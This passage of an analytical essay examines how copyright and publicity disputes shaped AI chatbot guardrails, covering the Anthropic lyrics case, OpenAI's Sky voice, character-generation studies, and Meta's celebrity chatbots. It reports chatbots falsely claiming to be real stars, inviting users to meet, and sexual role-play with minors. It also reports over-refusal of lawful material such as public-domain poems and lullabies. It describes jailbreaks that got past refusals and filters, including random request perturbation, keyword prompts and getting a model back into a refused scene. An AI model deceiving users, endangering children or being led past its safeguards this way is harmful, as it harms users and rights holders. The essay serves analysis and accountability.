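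The publishers rewrote those claims, citing the guardrails as evidence. Anthropic has to analyse what users ask and what Claude replies to block infringing answers, and the publishers argued that Anthropic therefore knew when Claude was giving out lyrics. According to Loeb & Loeb, Lee agreed in October 2025 that this could plausibly show actual knowledge and let the claims proceed.

That reasoning gives a developer some incentive not to monitor its chatbot closely, because it would be collecting evidence against itself when it could otherwise plead ignorance. The incentive may now be weaker, because the publishers dropped these claims in April 2026, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* narrowed liability for other people's infringement.

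The remaining claim is that Anthropic infringed directly. Anthropic argues that the person who types the prompt is the infringer and that the publishers' agents prompted many of the answers in evidence, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The publishers reply that Anthropic chose the training material and built the product that copies it, and that some users received lyrics they had not requested. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who testified that models should not output copyrighted content because it is against the law. The same disagreement would arise over the starship captain's lines, because a company's model writes them in response to a user's prompt.

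Anthropic says that training on the lyrics, along with billions of other works, was fair use and that it did not particularly need these lyrics. The publishers answer that this lack of need defeats the fair use defence, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Record labels, music groups and authors' organisations have filed briefs supporting the publishers, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, technology trade groups and a group of law professors have filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the list in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* (2026).

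Lee heard both sides on October 21, 2026 and did not rule that day. The publishers' lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months and could crowd human songwriters out of the market, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Lee asked how Claude's ability to write new lyrics threatened demand for the publishers' own songs. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that she also suggested "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. At another hearing, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her eventual decision on mash-ups will matter for AI characters because they mostly say new things in a familiar manner.

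The publishers' second lawsuit, filed in January 2026, may be better evidence of whether the guardrails work. It covers more than 20,000 songs and includes a claim that Anthropic downloaded pirated lyrics, which the publishers had been unable to add to the first case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). The publishers allege that Claude still reproduces their lyrics. Anthropic responded that the publishers gave no examples despite having had years to find one, and that they acknowledged it had "refined and expanded" the guardrails, according to MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers still can't show copyright infringement in US case* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that a judge later dismissed claims in that case but allowed the publishers to try again.

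The publishers' complaint included no examples, even though they had the money, lawyers and motive to look for them. The guardrails have therefore probably become much harder to get past, at least for lyrics, though the complaint doesn't prove that no examples exist.

### The Sky voice

OpenAI faced a different kind of claim, which it settled within days and without a judge. In September 2023, it had given ChatGPT five synthetic voices, including one called Sky. On May 13, 2024, it demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that listens and speaks in real time, and many people thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson. She had voiced an AI system that a man falls in love with in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her" that day.

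Johansson said in a statement a week later that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. She said he contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, but OpenAI released the voice before they could talk. Her lawyers then wrote to OpenAI twice to ask exactly how it had made Sky. OpenAI stopped offering the voice and apologised to Johansson for not communicating better. It maintained that Sky was another actress's natural voice and that it had cast that actress before approaching Johansson.

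*Midler* explains why the letters were effective. Ford's agency also asked a performer, was refused, and then used a voice that listeners took for hers. Altman's post would probably have helped Johansson too, as the "Vanna White" label helped White. But *Midler* requires deliberate imitation. The Washington Post reported, based on casting documents and interviews, that OpenAI hired the other actress months before it first approached Johansson and never mentioned Johansson or the film. If so, Johansson might well have lost, at least under *Midler*.

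The acoustic evidence was also mixed. NPR asked a laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. The laboratory's software rated Johansson's voice as more similar to Sky than 98 per cent of them, but it often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as even more similar.

OpenAI had strong reasons to give in anyway. It was about to sell a product based on a pleasant voice, and a trial would have required it to disclose how it chose that voice. The removal also affected the other actress, whose voice was taken out of the product without her having a say. It protected only one person, because deleting Sky did nothing to stop GPT-4o from imitating someone else.

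### Stopping GPT-4o from imitating people and singing

A model that produces sound directly can, in principle, copy any voice in its input. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, a safety document published in August 2024, reports that during testing the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI added two controls. It recorded voice actors and used their voices as the correct answers in fine-tuning, so that the model learned to speak only in those voices. It also built an output classifier that compares the model's speech with the selected voice as the speech is produced, and cuts it off if the two don't match.

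OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voices in its internal tests. About one in twenty of its alarms was false, and OpenAI warned that the classifier might cause too many refusals when people weren't speaking English.

The classifier works from a list of permitted voices, so OpenAI needs recordings of only the few actors it hired, whereas a blocklist would need one of every celebrity who might complain. Any other voice is a mismatch, whether it belongs to Johansson, a politician or the user's mother. Of all the controls in this period, this one most clearly protects people who never complained. However, it would have allowed Sky while Sky was on the list. It also doesn't check what an approved voice says, so it wouldn't stop an app from using one to play the captain, with her backstory and favourite oath.

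It is uncertain how much of this was due to the dispute with Johansson. In March 2024, before the dispute, OpenAI had announced Voice Engine, a tool that cloned a voice from fifteen seconds of audio, but held back a wide release because of the risk of impersonation. The system card also gives fraud and false information as the main reasons. The Sky dispute may have made OpenAI more careful, but the company would probably have built something similar anyway. Its later consent rules for Sora, a video app, are more clearly connected to complaints from rights holders.

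OpenAI's controls on music were cruder. The company trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material, including audio. It adapted its text filters to spoken conversations and added filters that detect and block music in the output. For the limited early release of the voice feature, it also instructed the model not to sing at all.

The last of these, a system instruction, applies even to songs that no music company has reported, but it distinguishes poorly between cases unless the developer spells them out. A ban on singing blocks this year's hits and also "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", which anyone may sing. Blocking such songs did not hurt the music industry, but it meant that a parent who wanted a lullaby could not get one.

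### Fifty characters and how to avoid them

Developers first had to block characters on a large scale in image generators. For DALL·E 3, its 2023 image model, OpenAI combined a blocklist, which refuses any request containing a forbidden name, with prompt rewriting. In prompt rewriting, a language model replaces the user's request with a longer one meant to produce something close but lawful. The image model receives only the new version.

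Users got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions on copyrighted characters and artists' styles. ChatGPT was not to mention or describe a copyrighted character, but to describe a different one with, for example, different hair or colours. It was also not to imitate the style of artists whose latest work dated from after 1912, which goes further than the law requires, because copyright does not protect a style.

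*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well such defences worked. The study tested five image models and one video model with 50 well-known characters from films, cartoons and games, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario. It used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to judge whether the character in each picture was recognisable. GPT-4V's answers matched those of human judges 82.5 per cent of the time. The main score was the number of characters, out of 50, that GPT-4V recognised.

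A defence could get a perfect score by refusing every request, so the researchers also measured whether users got roughly what they asked for. They listed each character's general traits, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. Another model estimated the probability that the picture showed those traits, and the researchers averaged these probabilities into a score between 0 and 1.

Playground v2.5, an openly available image model, produced about 60 per cent of the characters tested when prompted with their names, and about 48 per cent when prompted with descriptions of their looks that were about 60 words long and left out the names. A perfect name filter would therefore have left most of the problem in place. Sometimes two ordinary words were enough, as with "videogame, plumber", which consistently produced Mario.

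This happens because an image model learns from pictures paired with captions and associates words with whatever appears beside them most often. Nearly all pictures of video game plumbers show Mario, so the model associates the phrase with him. The researchers tested this by counting which words appeared most often alongside each character's name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images. Five of those words worked almost as well as a 60-word description at producing the character, and twenty worked better. A user who wanted an original plumber could easily get Nintendo's instead.

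Rewriting can fail for the same reason. Given only the word "Mario", the rewriting step removed the name but still clearly described Mario, requesting an original character of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. On average, rewritten prompts that failed contained more of the LAION words than those that succeeded.

The researchers then added negative prompts, which tell an image model what to avoid. Image models of this kind begin with random noise and remove it gradually. At each step the model makes one prediction for what the user wants and one for what the user does not want, and the software calculates:

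*result = unwanted + w × (wanted − unwanted)*

When *w* is greater than 1, the picture moves past the wanted prediction, further from the unwanted one. If the negative prompt contains "Mario" and "red hat", the plumber gradually loses his red hat and his resemblance to Mario. The main results for Playground v2.5, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Defence | Characters recognised, out of 50 | Match with general traits |
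|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Character's name as negative prompt | 23.7 | 0.76 |
| Prompt rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, with name as negative prompt | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewriting, with name and ten keywords as negative prompt | 4.3 | 0.81 |

The last combination also worked well on the other openly available image models. Stable Diffusion XL, for example, went from producing 33 characters to fewer than two. The combination was less effective on VideoFusion, the video model, which still produced about eleven. The researchers could not set negative prompts on DALL·E 3, but they found that some descriptions got past OpenAI's protections even when the character's name was blocked.

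These results are generous to the defences because He and colleagues mostly took for granted that the software could tell when a request points to Mario, which it must do before it can put "Mario" in the negative prompt. Their measure of what users want is also rather forgiving. Somebody who asks for Mickey Mouse and gets another cartoon mouse scores well, although that image is useless to a cartoonist who needs a recognisable Mickey for a parody. The defences can't tell a parody from a copy, so they would block both.

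### What later tests found in text

All the models in that experiment are now old. A chatbot is a harder case than an image model. An image model often fails to produce a character if the user misspells the name, as He and colleagues found, whereas a language model usually identifies the character anyway. The captain also has no single appearance, so a classifier would have to identify her from her manner and backstory over many messages.

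*CopyBench* (Chen et al., 2024) had models write stories and checked them against existing fiction for copied sentences, plot events and characters. GPT-4 copied fewer exact sentences than GPT-3.5 but more events and characters. This fits with developers guarding against word-for-word copying, which lawsuits such as the publishers' concentrate on and which a filter can detect. Such a filter can miss a borrowed character, because a model can reproduce one without copying any text.

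The controls did not reliably prevent even word-for-word copying. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked them to continue it exactly, and kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied and returned roughly three quarters of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers made random changes to the request until one worked. Claude then produced almost the entire novel. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and stopped after about 4 per cent of it.

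Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, less than two months after Judge Lee signed the agreement. The agreement gave the music publishers a way to report leaked lyrics, and they had teams of investigators to do so. Novelists had no such arrangement. Anthropic's principle against infringement also applied to books and made Claude refuse, but a fairly simple attack got past the refusal. The guardrails therefore gave some protection to works whose owners were not part of the lawsuit, though less than the publishers could reasonably expect for their songs.

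There is less evidence on wrongful refusals. Liu and colleagues built *SHIELD* (2024), a set of tests that includes public-domain texts alongside protected ones, because models sometimes also refuse to quote works that nobody owns. Models learn that they should usually decline requests for the full text of a famous poem, and without a list of copyright expiry dates, they have little basis for treating a poem from 1820 differently from one from 1990. Parody is harder still to judge because its legality depends on its purpose and its effect on the market. No public benchmark of parody or character role-play seems to have become standard, so developers have little outside pressure to measure how often they refuse lawful requests.

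### Reasons and prohibitions

Both companies have also published descriptions of how their models should behave, which affect what a model does when no filter applies. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, contained a short rule headed "Respect creators and their rights". Rules were the part of the document that neither users nor businesses building on the model could override. In OpenAI's three examples for this rule, the model should analyse a Robert Frost poem and summarise the plot of *1984*, but decline to supply the full text of a recent bestseller. OpenAI explained in a brief note that the first two uses were fair and the last was direct copying. It has revised the document several times since.

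That is a prohibition with a brief explanation, and it works well for cases like the ones it describes. It helps a model less with the starship captain, because a user who wants to talk to her is asking for neither an analysis nor a full text.

Anthropic's approach changed more. The principle Kaplan described in 2024 banned infringement, and the model applied it when comparing answers. The much longer constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 mostly explains what the company wants and why. It reserves absolute prohibitions for a handful of extreme dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and copyright is not among them. Under it, Claude should care about creators' rights and not help people infringe them, but should also recognise that analysis, brief quotation and parody are often legitimate and valuable.

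The difference between these controls matters most for people who never complained. A filter for 500 songs covers only those songs. A model trained to decline requests that resemble its training examples will protect somewhat more, including other lyrics and bestsellers, but it may also refuse hymns and nursery rhymes because the examples didn't show where to stop. A model that can apply the reasons creators have rights could, in theory, protect an unknown novelist and still help with a parody of a famous one. But it can also get the balance wrong, and a studio will find its judgement much harder to check than a list of names.

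Neither company relied only on giving its models reasons. Anthropic kept its filters and OpenAI kept its voice classifier, presumably because judges and rights holders care more about whether a model reproduced the lyrics than about what it understood. The explanations the models did receive were about creators. They give a model some grounds for declining to play the captain, or for playing her with restraint out of respect for the people who invented her, but it needs another source for reasons that concern the boy talking to her.

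## Chatbots of real people, licensed and unlicensed, 2024–August 2025

Anthropic never meant Claude to recite lyrics, and OpenAI denied that Sky was supposed to sound like Johansson. By contrast, a chatbot with a real person's name and photograph clearly imitates that person, so the main legal question is whether the person agreed. In 2024 and 2025, reporters and judges examined enough licensed and unlicensed chatbots to test whether those made under a contract with their subject treat users better than those made by strangers without asking.

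### A murdered teenager on Character.AI

Jennifer Ann Crecente was an eighteen-year-old high school senior in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that early on October 2, 2024, her father, Drew Crecente, found a Google alert about her on his phone. It led him to a Character.AI chatbot that used her name and photograph without anyone having asked him, along with a description that, NDTV reported, made her sound alive. According to Futurism, he runs a nonprofit on teen dating violence in her memory, which may be why he was watching for her name.

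Drew Crecente's brother Brian wrote about the chatbot on X, and Character.AI announced the same day that it had removed the chatbot. The Daily Dot reported that the chatbot had received 69 inquiries, while popular characters on the service had more than 20 million. In a letter to the company, Drew Crecente also demanded that it stop anyone from re-creating his daughter.

A right of publicity like Pennsylvania's probably would not have helped him much, because his daughter was not famous. His letter objected to commercial use but mainly described the distress to her family and friends. Character.AI probably acted because the story was spreading and made the company look terrible. A family without an alert might never have learned of a chatbot that so few people used.

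The problem had returned by March 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on Character.AI chatbots of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager whose mother had already been suing the company for months over his suicide. The company removed the chatbots Fortune pointed out and said it was constantly adding to a blocklist meant to stop users from creating such characters. It also said that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day, but Setzer's name was an obvious one to block because of the lawsuit.

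These removals spared the families further pain but did little for the people using the app. Drew Crecente would have objected to the chatbot even if it had always been kind, and his permission would not have changed which model wrote its replies.

### Meta's unlicensed celebrities

Meta offers its users a tool for building chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens that imitated stars, including Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two of Swift. Meta said she had made them to test the product. According to the figures her chatbots displayed, users had interacted with them more than 10 million times.

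Reuters tested the celebrity chatbots for several weeks. The chatbots often insisted they were the real stars, and they routinely made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them. One of the employee's Swift chatbots suggested that it and a tester write a love story about him and "a certain blonde singer". When asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots of adults produced realistic images of the stars in lingerie or in the bath. Users had also made chatbots of child actors, and one produced a shirtless picture of a sixteen-year-old.

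Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said its tools should not have produced intimate images of the adults or any images of the children, and blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement of Meta's rules. Those rules also banned "direct impersonation", but Stone said celebrity chatbots were acceptable if labelled as parody. Reuters found some without the label. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that the chatbots qualified for California's legal exception for entirely new work, since they simply used the stars' images. A parody label also does little for users if the chatbot keeps telling them it is the real Taylor Swift.

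Reuters' reporting prompted Meta to remove the employee's chatbots soon after the news agency began trying them, and to delete about a dozen celebrity chatbots shortly before the story came out. Stone would not discuss the removals. None of the stars had publicly asserted their legal rights by then. Hathaway's spokesman said she was considering her response, and representatives of the others declined to comment or did not reply.

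In this case, the stars' interests largely matched the users'. A man who believes Swift has invited him to her house may frighten her and humiliate himself, or worse. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that stalkers were already a serious danger to performers and that chatbots claiming to be those performers could add to it.

The same employee had also built chatbots that did not imitate any particular person, including one that cast the user as an eighteen-year-old peasant girl sold into sex slavery in ancient Rome. No celebrity could have demanded that chatbot's removal, but it disappeared with the rest of hers, presumably because reporters were looking at everything she had made.

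### Licensed voices and accounts posing as minors

In April, the Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reported that Meta had also agreed deals worth up to seven figures to use the voices of performers including John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench. People familiar with the matter said Meta had assured the performers that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that the contracts themselves restricted such use.

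The Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months. When the tests began in January 2025, Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, took part in sexual role-play with Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the user first gave an age and school grade. It behaved similarly in the licensed voices. Speaking as Cena, it moved on to a graphic sexual scene with a user who had said she was a 14-year-old girl.

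In another conversation, the tester asked the chatbot speaking as Cena what would happen if a police officer walked in after Cena had slept with a 17-year-old fan. It described his arrest for statutory rape and said he would lose his wrestling contract, titles and sponsors. The model could describe how such conduct would damage Cena's reputation, but it still played the scene. Meta AI often refused explicit requests or tried to steer young users to something more innocent, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get around this by asking it to go back to the earlier scene.

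Meta's product decisions made its promise to the performers harder to keep. At a hacking conference in 2023, contestants found Meta's chatbot harder to provoke than its rivals, but also more boring. According to people familiar with the episode, managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, thought the team was being too cautious. Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, despite employees' warnings about children. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

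Disney also objected, because the chatbot with Bell's voice had talked about romantic encounters as Princess Anna, whom Bell plays in *Frozen*. As with the *Cheers* robots, the performer could not license the character. Disney said it had never authorised such scenes and had demanded that Meta immediately stop misusing its intellectual property. It also mentioned the danger to minors. Representatives for Cena and Dench did not respond to the Journal, and Bell's spokesman declined to comment, so the only rights holder to complain in public was Disney, which had not approved the use. In September 2025, Disney made a broader demand of Character.AI.

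Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, but it changed its products after seeing the results. Accounts registered to minors could no longer use Meta AI for sexual role-play. The company also sharply limited explicit audio conversations in the licensed celebrity voices for all users, including adults.

These changes were limited. In tests shortly before publication, Meta AI still often played out romantic scenes with users who said they were underage. Meta also continued to host a user-made chatbot that posed as a sexualised schoolgirl, two months after the Journal had sent it transcripts. Meta had tightened its controls on the voices of three real adults, but the schoolgirl was an invented character with no owner, so nobody had a contract to enforce on her behalf.

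It is hard to know how much the contracts contributed to these limited changes. They were already in force when the chatbots misbehaved, and Meta acted only when a newspaper was about to publish. Meta's promise to the performers may explain why it put extra restrictions on their voices. The separate limits for teenagers' accounts look more like a response to the reporting on children.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

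A month later, Epic Games added an AI version of Darth Vader, the *Star Wars* villain, to its online game *Fortnite*. Players could talk to him, and he answered in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died in September 2024. Carcasole explains in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* that Jones had signed a deal letting Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, use his archived recordings for this kind of work. His family also approved of the *Fortnite* character. In a statement quoted in Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Voice Actor Union Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge*, they said Jones had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing Vader's voice.

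Clearer consent from a performer who has died would be hard to find. Even so, players soon tricked Vader into swearing and saying slurs in Jones's voice. According to PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic*, Epic had responded with a hotfix, a small repair released between full updates, by the time the actors' union filed a complaint about the character on May 19.

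Epic acted much faster than Meta. Consent doesn't explain the difference, because both the Jones family and Meta's performers had given it. Epic's failure was probably easier to notice, since a player who makes Darth Vader swear may show friends because it's funny, while a teenager in a sexual conversation with a chatbot has good reason to keep it private. Swearing is also easier to fix, because a filter can block a list of words. Recognising that a romantic scene is unacceptable may require information about the user's age and where the conversation is heading.

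The union's complaint was about employment. SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. According to IPWatchdog's *SAG-AFTRA Says Fortnite’s Use of AI Instead of Actors Is Unfair* (2025), the charge relied on one provision that forbids employers from interfering with workers' rights to organise and another that requires them to bargain with the workers' union.

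SAG-AFTRA said it welcomed the right of performers' estates to control digital replicas. It objected that Llama had not given notice or bargained over a voice that replaced the work of its members, some of whom had imitated Vader in video games. The law firm Proskauer likewise describes the dispute as more about process than technology.

If the union won, Llama might have to negotiate over pay and notice without changing how Vader talked to players. A union could bargain over what a voice says, because its members might not want copies of themselves using slurs. But in this case the union was mostly defending performers who had lost work to a voice willingly supplied by its owner's family.

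The technology has since spread beyond characters with such licences. Carcasole reports that in April 2026 Epic introduced Conversations, a feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add AI characters that talk with players.

### How a licence can set rules for behaviour

A licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, and the owner can attach limits to it, so it can regulate a chatbot's conduct in far more detail than a takedown notice can. A contract for the starship captain's voice could ban sexual conversations and political endorsements, bar users under 18, and forbid the chatbot from claiming to be the real actor or arranging to meet anyone. It could also require the developer to test the chatbot before release and after every model change, and to suspend the voice if the chatbot fails.

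The contract's wording affects what the actor can do about a breach. If the developer merely promises to prevent sexual conversations, she can sue for breach of contract, but she may have to show how much money she lost. If the contract permits only non-sexual conversations, a sexual one takes place without her permission, and she could also argue that the developer violated her right of publicity, much as if there had been no contract.

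A numerical limit on failures would also help. The agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers left open how well the guardrails had to work, but the actor's contract could allow at most one failure in 10,000 test conversations, including some on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. At that rate, a chatbot that holds ten million conversations will still break the rule about a thousand times, so the contract should also set a deadline for the developer to respond to each failure.

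The actor can't enforce these terms unless she discovers a breach, which will be hard because the conversations are private. To check on the captain, she would have to pose as a teenager and flirt with a chatbot that uses her voice. Meta's employees already knew that its AI could break the rules within a few prompts, even after a tester said she was 13. They warned their managers, but no one has reported that they warned the performers. An actor with enough bargaining power could demand regular test results or hire an independent tester. Otherwise, she depends on journalists and on complaints from fans to learn of a breach.

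Users usually cannot enforce the contract, because only the parties to it can sue over it unless they meant to give an outsider that right. A careful developer would rule that out in writing. The parents of a 14-year-old could not simply sue Meta for breaking its promise to Cena. Cena could, but he might prefer not to, because a lawsuit would link his name to the conversations he wanted to avoid and might end a lucrative deal.

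### Two voice actors and some chat messages

Performers can set such limits without being famous or having lawyers. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025) considered claims by two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, against Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. At this early stage of the case, Judge Oetken had to assume the actors' account was true and decide whether the law would give them a remedy, and he did not order Lovo to stop anything.

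According to the actors, Lovo employees contacted them through the freelance marketplace Fiverr without revealing whom they worked for. Before sending his recordings, Lehrman asked for a guarantee that they would be used only for the buyer's research project, and the buyer agreed. Sage's buyer told her that her recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400, then sold clones of their voices to subscribers under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

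The actors found out by chance, from a podcast episode that used Lehrman's cloned voice as narrator. When their lawyer wrote to Lovo in August 2023, the company replied that it had permission, that few people used the voices, and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say both voices remained available. Without access to Lovo's systems, a performer has little chance of proving that the company has deleted every copy of a voice.

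Oetken allowed the contract claims to continue. The messages described the recordings, the limits on their use and the price, which was plausibly enough for a written contract under New York law even though Lovo's representatives had used screen names. A freelancer who asks a few questions by message may therefore limit how an AI company can use her voice for years.

He also allowed claims under New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids businesses to use a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law excluded digital copies of living people because legislators had mentioned digital replicas only when they extended protection to the dead. Oetken disagreed because courts had already applied the older provisions to computer-generated images, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. Lovo's use of invented names for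 the clones did not defeat the claims. The law's protection of voices resembles the rule in *Midler*, except that the actors need not be widely known.

Most of the federal claims failed. Trademark law protects a voice that identifies who is behind a product, but the actors' voices were mainly the product itself. Copyright law allows imitation of a recording, as in *Midler*, so a clone that speaks new sentences does not infringe, however close the resemblance. But Oetken let Sage pursue a copyright claim over Lovo's use of her original recording. He dismissed the claims about training Lovo's model on the recordings, but let the actors refile them with more detail.

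The claims under New York's consumer protection laws came closest to addressing the interests of Lovo's customers. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to everything they made. If the actors are right, subscribers who used the clones could be sued themselves, and what they bought was worth less than Lovo said. The actors could sue over this because they competed with Lovo and had lost business. The danger to customers was legal expense, and nobody claimed that "Kyle Snow" had said anything harmful to them.

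### A chatbot and a voice cloner in Indian courts

Indian judges went further and ordered companies to stop. The actor Jackie Shroff sued many defendants over T-shirts, posters, videos, ringtones and an AI chatbot. In May 2024, Justice Narula of the Delhi High Court granted some of what Shroff asked for in *Jaikishan Kakubhai Saraf v. The Peppy Store* (Narula, 2024). The order was temporary and was made before the chatbot company had given its side.

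The order barred that company from commercially using an unlicensed chatbot with attributes of Shroff's persona. Narula relied on Shroff's personality rights, and wrote that refusing to act would hurt Shroff financially and harm his right to live with dignity. In one short paragraph on the chatbot, he found on a preliminary view that it violated Shroff's rights because users could chat with it and it answered as Shroff would. He did not consider whether it had said anything rude, false or dangerous.

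Narula considered a YouTube compilation of Shroff's interviews much more carefully. Its creator had added sunglasses, a gold chain and the caption "Thug Life", which Shroff's lawyers called derogatory. Narula looked up the phrase, concluded that people generally meant it as a compliment, and noted that such videos give many young people an income. He declined to block the video before hearing from its creator, because doing so might discourage free expression. People who write chatbots or talk to them could make some of the same arguments, but nobody had made them in court for this chatbot.

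Two months later, the Bombay High Court considered a complaint by Arijit Singh, one of India's most popular singers, about AI platforms that could turn any recording into his voice. One allegedly relied on 456 of his songs. Chagla (2024), in *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP*, held provisionally that merely making such a tool available without a celebrity's permission violates his personality rights. Justice Chagla was shocked by how exposed performers were to these tools and thought the tools could threaten Singh's livelihood. He also noted that Singh had chosen not to endorse brands for several years.

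The order, again temporary and made without hearing the defendants, barred them from exploiting Singh's name, voice, singing style or image without consent. It specifically covered AI voice models, voice-conversion tools and digital avatars that imitate him. Chagla added that the order could operate as a dynamic injunction, which is meant to cover new copies of the same infringement without a new lawsuit each time and is therefore harder to evade than a takedown notice.

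Some defendants had posted videos that taught viewers how to clone celebrities' voices. Chagla thought removing the videos would be excessive, and ordered the defendants only to cut every reference to Singh. This was a sensible way to protect Singh without suppressing more speech than necessary, but viewers could still learn from the edited videos how to clone the voices of other singers or of people they knew.

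The Shroff order has since been used against a much larger chatbot company. In a 2026 case, the actress Sonakshi Sinha sued Character.AI's owner and others over chatbots that impersonated her. She said some of them produced obscene content. Verdictum reports that the Delhi High Court granted her interim relief and cited Shroff's case. In the passages BananaIP quotes, the court relies on her right to control her name and likeness and on the value of endorsements as a source of income. The obscenity may have made the matter more urgent, but Sinha did not need it to establish her rights.

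### When a star's reputation protects the user

Stars and users do share some interests, and a star is often better placed to act. Cena would not want his voice in a sexual conversation with a child, whether or not anyone could prove harm, and the child's parents might never learn of it. If Cena obtained an effective ban, it would protect every child who spoke to that voice, including those who would never have told anyone.

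Stars also have good reason to object to chatbots that claim to be human. The unlicensed Taylor Swift chatbots deceived users about whom they were talking to and encouraged them to turn up at Swift's home, so a rule against impersonating her would have protected both her and the users. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, warns that voice-cloning tools threaten the public as well as rights holders, because a scammer can imitate a friend or relative and ask for money. A general requirement to get consent before cloning a voice would help prevent these scams, but an order that protects only Arijit Singh would not, since the scammers imitate people the victim knows.

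This argument works best when a company treats a star's complaint as a sign of a wider problem and fixes the whole system. Meta could have responded to the Cena tests by making every chatbot refuse sexual role-play with anyone who appeared to be a child. It restricted teenagers' accounts, but the Journal found gaps almost immediately. Protecting only the famous voice costs less, and a contract with Cena gives a company no reason to do more.

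A celebrity's involvement in a chatbot may do little to protect users. Reuters reported the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems, who had a fatal fall after setting out for New York City because one of Meta's chatbots had asked him to come and see it there. This chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had earlier created with Kendall Jenner. It is unclear what Jenner had agreed to or whether the agreement covered the variant. Meta let both this chatbot and the unlicensed Swift chatbots invite people to meet them, and its work with Jenner on the original persona had not prevented this.

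Consent may even increase the risk. Meta bought the celebrity voices to make its chatbots more popular, and a teenager may well trust an official John Cena chatbot more than an obvious fake. A star who grants a licence also gives up the simplest legal argument, that the company had no right to use the voice at all, and can only dispute the terms of a private contract.

Protecting a celebrity's reputation is also a poor way to prevent harms that don't cause a scandal. Some Meta employees worried about young people forming intense attachments to chatbots. The effects of these attachments on mental health are still largely unknown. A lonely fifteen-year-old boy might spend four hours every night talking to a licensed chatbot of a wrestler that is cheerful, never swears and never mentions sex. This wouldn't breach the wrestler's contract and may even improve his image. If his fee depends on how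 much people use the chatbot, he earns more as the boy becomes more dependent on it.

The star's interest sometimes conflicts with the user's. The actor who played the starship captain might reasonably ask that her voice never discuss suicide, because one bad answer could end up in a newspaper beside her photograph. The developer could comply by having the captain change the subject or end the conversation whenever suicide comes up. That would protect the actor well, but a boy who had just told the captain that he wanted to hurt himself would be better off if she took him seriously, gave him the number of a crisis line and urged him to tell his parents.

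## Disney's letter to Character.AI and the removal of its characters, September 2025

In late September 2025, Disney told Character.AI to stop offering chatbots of its characters, and by the end of the month Character.AI said it had removed them. Disney had objected that spring to Meta's romantic scenes with Princess Anna, but its letter to Character.AI went much further. Along with copyright and trademark claims, the letter cited a study in which chatbots on Character.AI made sexual advances to accounts registered to children. Midler, White and the music publishers had won concessions or money without mentioning safety.

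### Fifty hours as five invented children

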